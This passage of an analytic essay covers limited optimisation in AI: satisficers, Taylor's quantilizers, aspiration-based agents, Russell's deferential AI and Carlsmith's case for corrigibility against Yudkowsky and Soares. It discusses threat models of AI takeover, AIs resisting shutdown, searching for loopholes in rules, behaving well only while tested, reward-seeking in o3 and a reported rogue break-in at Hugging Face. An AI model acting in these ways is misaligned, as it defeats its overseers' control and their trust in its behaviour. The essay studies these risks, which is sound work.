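A simple model shows how both could be right. Suppose the value of the best option found grows with the square root of the number examined, as it does for one heavy-tailed distribution. If a funder examines *n* options before it starts and could examine *k* more by spending its entire budget on research, then spending a fraction *s* of the budget on research achieves good in proportion to

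(1 − *s*)√(*n* + *ks*).

A new funder, which has examined no options (*n* = 0), should spend a third of its budget on searching. A funder that has already examined half the number of options its whole budget could pay to examine should stop searching and give the money away. The model leaves out errors in the estimates and any use of the research in later years, which affect the answer in opposite directions. Still, some of this disagreement may be about how far the search has already gone.

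The same reader thought that sending too many people into AI safety research was simply maximising done badly, since a movement that allocated its people well would need many kinds of worker. This is a fair reply to much of Manheim's case, but not to his point about pushing too hard on a goal that people understand poorly, because better coordination would only help them push harder.

### Is "less optimised" another word for "worse"?

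Carlsmith raises the obvious challenge to any proposal of this kind. Leaving aside things like moral uncertainty, how could a less optimised future be desirable, if that just means a worse one?

Aiming for good enough can't be defensible if the objective is known to be right. A future with a lower score is worse, because the score measures everything that matters. It already includes friendship, hobbies and freedom from constant calculation, to whatever extent they are valuable, as well as the time and effort people spend on optimising. Slote, Scheffler and Chappell offer reasons why a person might be allowed to do less than the best, but the resulting world would still be worse.

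An objective that is only a proxy is another matter, because "less optimised" then refers to the proxy and "worse" refers to what people really want. Suppose an official scores plans for a city by their effect on health, and the score leaves out freedom:

| Plan | Health | Freedom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Moderate reform | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Highest health score | 100 | 0 | 100 |

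Choosing the moderate reform over the one with the highest health score loses 20 points if only health matters, but gains 25 if freedom matters equally. An official who is unsure should choose the highest health score only if they are more than about 56% confident that health is all that matters.

That is still a maximiser's calculation, and it fits the exception Carlsmith makes for moral uncertainty. An official who could fill in the whole table would not need to satisfice. The case is harder if nobody has thought of freedom, because the table then has no column for it and the official can't work out where to stop. Stopping early is then a bet that the most extreme plans have hidden harms greater than their visible benefits. Gao and colleagues' experiments make the bet look reasonable for learned scores, since the quality of the answers rose at first and then fell. But the risk of hidden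 harm would be a bad reason to refuse the moderate reform, which is probably not extreme enough to cause much of it.

A standard also has to exclude the dangerous options, and a minimum score doesn't. If the official accepts any plan that scores at least 80 for health, the plan that eliminates freedom passes easily. Simon's rule of taking the first acceptable option offers some protection in practice, because people usually start with plans close to what they already do. A machine might search in a different order and so lose that protection.

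Simon expected people to learn from experience where to set the standard for "good enough". A donor who gives every year can do this. If a programme damages something the estimates left out, the donor can be more cautious the next year. A civilisation deciding how to use distant galaxies might get only one attempt, and might not discover that its standard was wrong until it had already committed the galaxies to a particular use.

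## Can an AI be built to optimise less?

If people may get only one attempt at the largest decisions, they have good reason to want machines that don't need a perfect objective. One simple idea is to build a satisficing machine, which has a standard to meet instead of a quantity to maximise. It might aim for an expected nine paperclips, and stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. It seems to have no reason to turn the Earth into more paperclips.

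Satisficing excludes only plans that fall short of a set standard, so turning the Earth into paperclips can be acceptable. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, pointed out that building a maximiser can be acceptable too. A maximiser can't on average score worse than a satisficer in the same position, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. If a satisficer can rewrite its own code, becoming a maximiser may be the easiest way to meet its standard.

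One of Armstrong's readers showed that becoming a maximiser can be the only way for a satisficer to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse in order to get ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so she expects an average of 8.5 and misses her target. A maximiser would refuse the nine and expect an average of nine. Sally can therefore meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss, or by committing in advance to act like one.

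The title of Armstrong's post, "Satisficers want to become maximisers", overstates the case when the target is easy to meet. A satisficer that already expects to reach its target of nine paperclips has no reason to become a maximiser, but also no reason not to. Its behaviour depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, which the satisficing rule doesn't specify.

Several readers suggested capping the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. This stops the machine from gambling on a tiny chance of an astronomical number of paperclips. But the machine is still a maximiser, because it tries to make sure that it has nine. Armstrong worried that it would count them obsessively. It might also use enormous resources to protect them from every conceivable threat.

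A standard can also be too high to be useful. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a learning agent that scores each action by multiplying its share of past trials by its average result minus the target. Suppose the agent has used action A in 90% of trials, with an average result of 0.6, and action B in 10%, with an average of 0.5. With a target of 0.55, A scores 0.045 and B scores −0.005, so the agent sticks with A. With a target of 0.8, A scores −0.18 and B scores −0.03, so the agent tries B. If no action can reach the target, the agent never settles on one. That may be harmless in a simulation, but an agent in the real world could do a lot of damage by endlessly trying new things.

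### Choosing at random from the better options

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more careful design called a quantilizer. It works in four steps:

1. Start with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability. This might be the probability that a person doing the job would take that action.
2. Rank the actions by their expected score on the objective.
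3. Keep the highest-ranked actions whose base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction, *q*.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

When *q* is 100%, the quantilizer imitates the base. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions the base includes.

The earlier example of a language model with three possible answers shows the effect of *q*. The model gave the good answer A 49% of the time, the mediocre answer B 49% of the time, and the bad answer C 2% of the time, but C had the highest proxy score.

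| *q* | Chance of picking C | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.70 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

A moderate *q* gives better answers than imitation, while a very small one gives the same bad answer as a maximiser.

Taylor proved a limit on how much harm a quantilizer can do compared with its base. Let *D*(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and *c*(*a*) the action's hidden harm, which is zero or more.

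1. If *a* isn't in the top fraction, *Q*(*a*) is zero. If it is, the quantilizer divides its base probability by *q*. (An action on the boundary may get less.) So *Q*(*a*) is never more than *D*(*a*)/*q*.
2. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) over all actions.
3. That sum is at most the sum of *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*)/*q*, which is 1/*q* times the expected cost of the base.

If a person would take a disastrous action once in 100,000 times, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% will take it at most once in 1,000 times. This holds even if the objective mistakenly ranks the disaster above everything else, in which case a maximiser would always choose it.

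This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, and no other method can guarantee a better trade-off between score and safety with the same information. *When to use quantilization* explains why. If a method makes some action *t* times as likely as the base does, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the method's expected harm would then be *t* times the base's. So guaranteeing safety means capping *t*. The highest-scoring method under a cap of *t* is a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*t*, which makes the best-scoring actions *t* times as likely as the base does until the probabilities add up to one.

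The same reasoning counts against methods that choose a single action, even if they subtract a penalty for straying from the base, because all the hidden harm might lie in that action. Keeping the best of *n* sampled answers is safer because it makes any answer at most *n* times as likely. Keeping the best of 100 therefore also limits the chance of disaster in the example to one in 1,000. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes this method as simple and almost as good as a quantilizer.

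### What a quantilizer can't do

The guarantee depends on a safe base. If people would cause the disaster once in 100 times, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% could cause it every time. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, says that quantilizing depends strongly on how the base is specified. A good base also helps with Armstrong's problem. People rarely respond to a task by building a maximiser, so a quantilizer would rarely do so either.

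A base that ignores human behaviour offers no such protection. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that many decision rules besides maximising tend to favour power, including a quantilizer whose base makes every option equally likely. That is a good reason to choose the base carefully, but it doesn't count against a base learned from sensible people.

The guarantee also weakens when the machine makes many choices. At a risk of one in 1,000 each time, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 choices is 63%, compared with about 1% for the people it imitates. The risk can grow even more in plans with several steps, because the increases in likelihood at each step multiply. If a harmful plan takes five steps and the machine picks each step from the top 10%, the whole plan can be 100,000 times as likely as it is for the people. *Quantilal control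 for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it assumes that the harms are independent.

The cap on disasters is also a cap on brilliance. If people would find a certain cure for a disease once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% would find it at most once in 10,000. Lowering *q* improves those odds but weakens the safety guarantee. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the guarantee as the average score of the selected actions minus *k*/*q*, where *k* is the base's average hidden cost. With some invented scores and *k* = 1, it works out like this:

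| *q* | Average score | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 9 |
| 10% | 25 | 15 |
| 1% | 40 | −60 |

Taking the top 10% is the best of the three choices here. If the selected actions scored only slightly better than typical ones, imitation would be best.

Carey also shows that the guarantee no longer holds if an action's hidden benefits, as well as its hidden costs, can be unlimited. People do many valuable things that no score measures, such as warning a colleague about a danger, and a quantilizer may drop these because they don't raise its score. Only pure imitation is then sure to keep them. Quantilizing therefore protects better against strange new harms than against the loss of goods that people provide without being asked, which is the kind of loss Yudkowsky feared.

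Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games, using recordings of people playing as the base. In each game a maximiser found a way to score highly without doing what the designer wanted:

- In a driving game that rewarded being far to the right, the car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.
- In a walking game that rewarded leaning forward, the figure fell over.
- In pinball, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely.

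Quantilizers did better than the maximiser in all three games. They clearly beat imitation only in the walking game, with *q* = 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Pinball was the only game in which the theory guaranteed a quantilizer's performance, and even there the proof didn't strictly apply, because the quantilizers tested learned from a limited number of recordings (380 for pinball) and only approximated the ideal rule.

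*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that sees false rewards in a few states of its world. The agent visits every state, then picks one of the high-reward states at random and stays there. If 200 states appear to have high rewards and ten of those are false, it has a 5% chance of ending up in a false one, whereas a maximiser would always choose a false one if it appeared to have the highest reward. But visiting every state first would be very dangerous in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

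These tests are small and old by the standards of AI. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter.

### Aiming for a range

A quantilizer still prefers higher scores, but *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that don't. The user lists several quantities and a range of acceptable combinations, called an aspiration. In one of the paper's examples, the agent is told to buy ten oranges or apples, in any mixture, for at most one euro each. The agent tries to make the expected totals fall within the range and gets no credit for doing better.

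With only one quantity, the method is fairly easy to follow. Imagine an agent that has to achieve an expected total of 6:

1. It picks any action it likes. This one can lead to expected totals between 7 and 10, so the closest it can get to the target is 7.
2. It picks a second action that errs in the other direction. This one can lead to totals between 0 and 4, so the closest is 4.
3. It takes the first action with a probability of two thirds and the second with a probability of one third. The average is then (2/3 × 7) + (1/3 × 4) = 6.
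4. It adopts 7 or 4 as its new target, depending on which action it took, and repeats the process at the next step.

Dima and colleagues prove that this works for several quantities at once if the original aspiration is achievable. Even an agent that starts with a minimum and no maximum, like a satisficer, may later set itself targets below the best it could do.

The agent can use its free choice in the first step to act more safely. It can prefer actions that resemble what people usually do, and avoid states from which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether by malfunctioning or on purpose. Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimising for either preference, because that would be another form of extreme optimisation. Instead, the agent should choose safer actions more often while keeping some randomness, since a random action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful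 way".

An aspiration can leave something out, like any other objective. An agent that stole ten oranges would have paid less than a euro for each, so the safety measures would have to prevent the theft. The guarantee also covers only averages. A 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of nothing average 6, but the result is always either 10 or nothing. The agent can reduce this problem by preferring actions with less variable results.

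The method also requires an accurate model of a finite world that never returns to an earlier state. In the only experiments with numerical results, Dima and colleagues measured how quickly the program finds the policies it needs for its calculations in small random environments. They did not measure whether it behaves safely. The number of rounds seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities, which suggests that the method is computationally practical, but it is unknown whether it would make a powerful AI safe.

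Jobst Heitzig, one of Dima's co-authors, has since worked on an objective that doesn't require anyone to specify what people should want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that an AI should increase people's power, meaning their ability to pursue a wide variety of goals. The measure of power penalises inequality and risk, so making one person enormously powerful would not compensate for leaving others helpless. The AI maximises it only "softly", by choosing better actions more often than worse ones instead of always choosing the best. The paper cautiously concludes that this might be safer than giving an AI a direct account of what is good. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) develops the proposal and proves that some of the desired properties require a formula of a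 particular form.

Human power is a promising target because it lets people correct mistakes about everything else, but it is still a proxy. An AI that overestimated how much power a policy gave people would pursue the policy because of that error. Soft maximising would reduce the damage but not eliminate it.

### Machines that aren't sure what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell instead proposes an AI whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out uncertain what they are. Such an AI has a reason to let people stop it, because it can learn something about what they want from their decision to do so.

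For example, suppose the AI has a plan worth 10 to its user if the user likes the result and −10 otherwise. The AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the user will like it.

- If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2.
- If it asks, and the user approves only good plans, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

So the AI asks, and it would still ask if the user wrongly rejected one good plan in 20, since asking would then be worth 5.7.

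The problem arises when the AI has learned more. If it is 99% sure that the user will like the plan, going ahead is worth 9.8 and asking the same fallible user is worth about 9.4, so the AI does better by ignoring the user. With these numbers, it stops deferring once its confidence passes about 95%.

Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. It is harmless if the AI has learned the user's preferences correctly, but an AI that had never considered one of those preferences could be very confident and wrong. Carlsmith adds that uncertainty gives an AI a reason to look for evidence in ways people would object to, such as scanning their brains. Deference might last longer if people's preferences kept changing, or if the AI always allowed for errors in its own model of them. But the AI would still defer because it found people informative, and a capable enough AI might find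 better sources of information.

### Refusing to go rogue

Carlsmith wants an AI to accept human control for a different reason. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose central argument Carlsmith summarises roughly as follows:

1. Current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
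2. The world such an AI would most like to create is worth almost nothing to humans.
3. A superintelligent AI would be able to take over and create that world.
4. So if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will take over and leave a world that is almost worthless to humans.

This resembles Yudkowsky's argument from 2009, but he now expects a much bigger error. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky explains that the book doesn't rely much on fragile value because current technology is too crude to produce a near miss, such as an AI that values love and happiness but not music. He expects an AI whose goals look roughly right in training but turn out to be entirely different outside it.

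Carlsmith has some doubts about how strange AIs will be. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early. Natural selection, by contrast, couldn't have made humans care directly about spreading their genes, because early humans had no concept of genes. He also thinks that people who count bad behaviour by AIs as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. In his appendix on value fragility, he adds that the characters AI systems adopt today may not be far from the human range, and might come closer to some ideals of virtue than many people do.

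But he thinks the book may be right that AI motives will be strange, and for the sake of argument he grants that value is fragile. He concludes that nobody should use current methods to build an AI they would trust to run the universe. Developers should aim for a corrigible AI, which follows instructions and refuses to go rogue. (By "rogue" he means things like resisting shutdown or taking over the world.)

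For this purpose, how the AI judges actions matters more than what future it would like. An honest person won't tell one lie now to avoid telling five later. Similarly, Carlsmith's ideal AI would ask of each action whether it follows the instructions. If told to shut down, it would do so, even though it would then follow no more instructions. An AI that maximised the number of instructions it followed over its lifetime would have a reason to resist shutdown.

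Such an AI could still work hard towards a distant result when someone asked it to, and it would stop if the instructions changed. Carlsmith compares it to a virtuous person who saves children's lives because virtue requires it.

Carlsmith expects this kind of motive to tolerate errors much better than a goal for the whole future. He imagines two AIs, one that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The two might disagree about some bizarre cases and still both refuse to lie in the cases that matter. He compares this to an image classifier, which can reliably recognise new photographs of cats even if its concept of a cat is a bit odd. Producing the most cat-like image possible is much harder, because a search for the highest score will find whatever is odd about the concept.

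This is a good reply to the argument from fragile value, because a rule that filters out bad actions doesn't have to be a target for optimisation. Carlsmith points out that nobody has made a comparable case that corrigibility is fragile, which would require showing that slightly wrong rules usually lead to a catastrophic grab for power.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better near-term aim, but they expect the attempt to fail. One reason they give is that if an AI has many drives, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", so the AI will always have a use for a little more matter and energy. With 50 independent drives that each have a 5% chance of being open-ended, for example, the chance that at least one will be is 92%.

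Carlsmith replies that wanting more isn't the same as deciding to take over. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI. He also notes that an AI might have one strange drive, such as a fixation on reward, instead of many.

They also argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations quite unlike those in its training, because it would have more options. Carlsmith agrees that this could happen but doesn't think it has to. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no real chance of going rogue, and then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it important work. They could also keep training it on the tasks it actually performs.

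A more theoretical reason comes from Yudkowsky's coherence arguments, which hold that agents who don't maximise a consistent utility function can lose something they value and gain nothing in return. For instance, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay for each swap and end up with the item they started with but less money. Carlsmith answers that an agent with firm rules can have consistent preferences at any one moment. He also doubts that the losses are large enough to matter, since charm and energy seem to contribute much more to a person's success than immunity to this kind of trick.

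Carlsmith is more worried that companies will give AIs long-term goals on purpose. Customers will want an AI that can make money over several years, and power helps with that. He observes that planning for the next ten years is very different from planning for all future galaxies, and that many useful AIs, such as those that monitor other AIs, need no long-term goals. But he accepts that some AIs will have both a reason to seek power and a rule against it.

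### Rules under pressure

Carlsmith concedes that combining the two creates serious difficulties. The best known is the "nearest unblocked neighbour". An AI that won't lie, but has goals that a takeover would serve, may find a way to take over without technically lying. A rule that works well as a filter can fail when the AI searches for gaps in it, because the search makes the rule a target of optimisation. Suppose a rule mistakenly permits one rogue plan in 1,000. An AI that happens upon a single rogue plan has a 0.1% chance of finding it permitted. If the rule's errors are independent, an AI that examines 10,000 such plans is almost certain to find at least one that is permitted.

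It is also hard to decide how much weight to give a rule. If it has too little, the AI will break it when the stakes are high. If it is absolute, the AI may put avoiding the slightest chance of breaking it above everything else, and do nothing useful. Carlsmith's best guess is that rules should have a large but limited weight. A rule against lying must also stop the AI from building another AI to lie for it, and the AI's concept of lying must survive changes in how it understands the world.

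Checking whether any of this has worked may be the hardest problem. An AI could behave well in tests because it knew they were tests. Even if it weren't pretending, developers would have to use its behaviour in safe situations to predict how it would act when it first had a real chance to seize power. A reader of the essay argued that an AI that only wants reward will behave well for as long as it can't escape control, so its good behaviour up to that point is weak evidence about what it will do once it can escape. The promise-breaking test on o3 supports this to some extent, although it used versions of the model without safety training.

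The same reader thought that rules which conflict with an AI's main goal will always come under this kind of pressure. They thought it would be better to make the main goal safe, for instance by having the AI aim to empower the person it works for. Heitzig and Potham's proposal has a similar motive. Making the main goal safe would remove the conflict, but developers would again need an objective that remains good when an AI pursues it hard.

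Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic when he published the essay, doesn't think his proposal is safe. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on superhuman AIs to refuse power when their drives are strange. He hopes that AIs of intermediate ability, which people can still restrain, will follow instructions about as reliably as chatbots did in 2025 and help find a better method before anyone builds superintelligence. The break-in at Hugging Face eight months after the essay's publication showed that such AIs don't always refuse rogue acts.

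### Making rebellion a bad bargain

Other recent proposals are meant to make rebellion unattractive to an AI even if it has the wrong goals. One is to build risk-averse AIs. In the version Forethought describes, each additional unit of resources is worth less to the AI than the last. The AI still maximises expected utility, but it would rather have a modest payment for certain than a small chance of gaining all the universe's resources.

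For example, if *x* units of resources are worth *x*/(*x* + 1) to the AI, one unit is worth 0.5 and a million units are worth almost 1. If the AI were sure of receiving one unit for cooperating, it would gamble on a million only if its chance of success were above 50%. If it were sure of nine units, the chance would have to be above 90%. An AI that valued every unit equally would give up one sure unit for any chance better than one in a million.

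A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that a powerful AI of this kind would rebel only once nobody could stop it, whereas small, failed rebellions might have warned people in time. The reply was that developers could pay AIs for convincing evidence that they or other AIs are misaligned, which would provide a similar warning without the damage. This seems sensible, as long as the AI believes that it will be paid and that developers won't remove its goals if it reveals them.

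Some unintended goals may be so easy to satisfy that developers could just satisfy them. They could give an AI that cares about its score nearly the highest score on every task, plus a small bonus for good work, unless someone catches it undermining human control. If the AI gets 99% of what it wants this way and is 90% confident that the arrangement will continue, it should prefer cooperation to any takeover with less than an 89% chance of success, assuming that a failed attempt would get it nothing. The kind of reward-seeking that researchers measured in o3 is an obvious candidate for this approach.

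But an AI may also have ambitious goals that nobody can easily satisfy. Once it no longer needs to worry about its score, those goals might have more influence over what it does. It might also stop making an effort, since it would get most of its reward anyway. And neither a payment nor a high score will restrain an AI that is practically certain to win. Even an easily satisfied AI could have a reason to take over if it wanted to make sure that nobody ever stopped the payments, which is the same problem as with the machine that guards its nine paperclips too carefully.

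### Would a less optimising AI survive competition?

Each of these designs gives something up. Carlsmith observes that an AI that won't break the law will find it harder to make money than one that will, at least when the crime would go unpunished. If customers and investors prefer whatever performs best, the more restrained systems might disappear.

How quickly that happens depends on how much restraint slows growth. Say two companies start out equal, and the unrestrained one grows by 20% a year. If the restrained one grows by 18%, it will be about 15% smaller after ten years and less than half the size after 50. If it grows by only 10%, it will be less than half the size after ten years and about 1/78 of the size after 50. So there is plenty of time to change the rules of the competition only if the slowdown is small. Quantilizers may be at a particular disadvantage, because they can't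 reliably do things that people almost never do, and customers increasingly pay for such things.

Optimising less can sometimes improve performance. In the experiments on learned scores, too much optimisation made the answers worse for the user, so a company selling such a system has a commercial reason to limit it. Carlsmith similarly expects customers to want AIs that follow instructions, including instructions to act safely. This commercial incentive is much weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the customer or appears only after the sale. A customer may be happy with an AI that makes money by deceiving other people, for example. Laws against fraud and pollution exist because competition alone doesn't prevent them, and restrained AI would probably need similar legal protection.

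Laws may not be enough if a single unrestrained system could overpower all the others. One reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that careful developers might have to build an AI with long-term goals of its own, if they could do so safely, to stop somebody careless from building a worse one. Carlsmith had heard a related concern, that attack will be so much easier than defence that a world of obedient AIs can't last. On this view, someone would eventually build an AI to rule the world on their behalf, unless a benevolent AI already ruled it or governments enforced limits on AI development. He replies that nobody has adequately defended the assumption that attack will be so much easier. If it turns out to be true, he would want people to ask corrigible superintelligences to help them decide what to do. He accepts that the answer might be to enforce some limits on AI development, though enforcing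 them would have serious risks.
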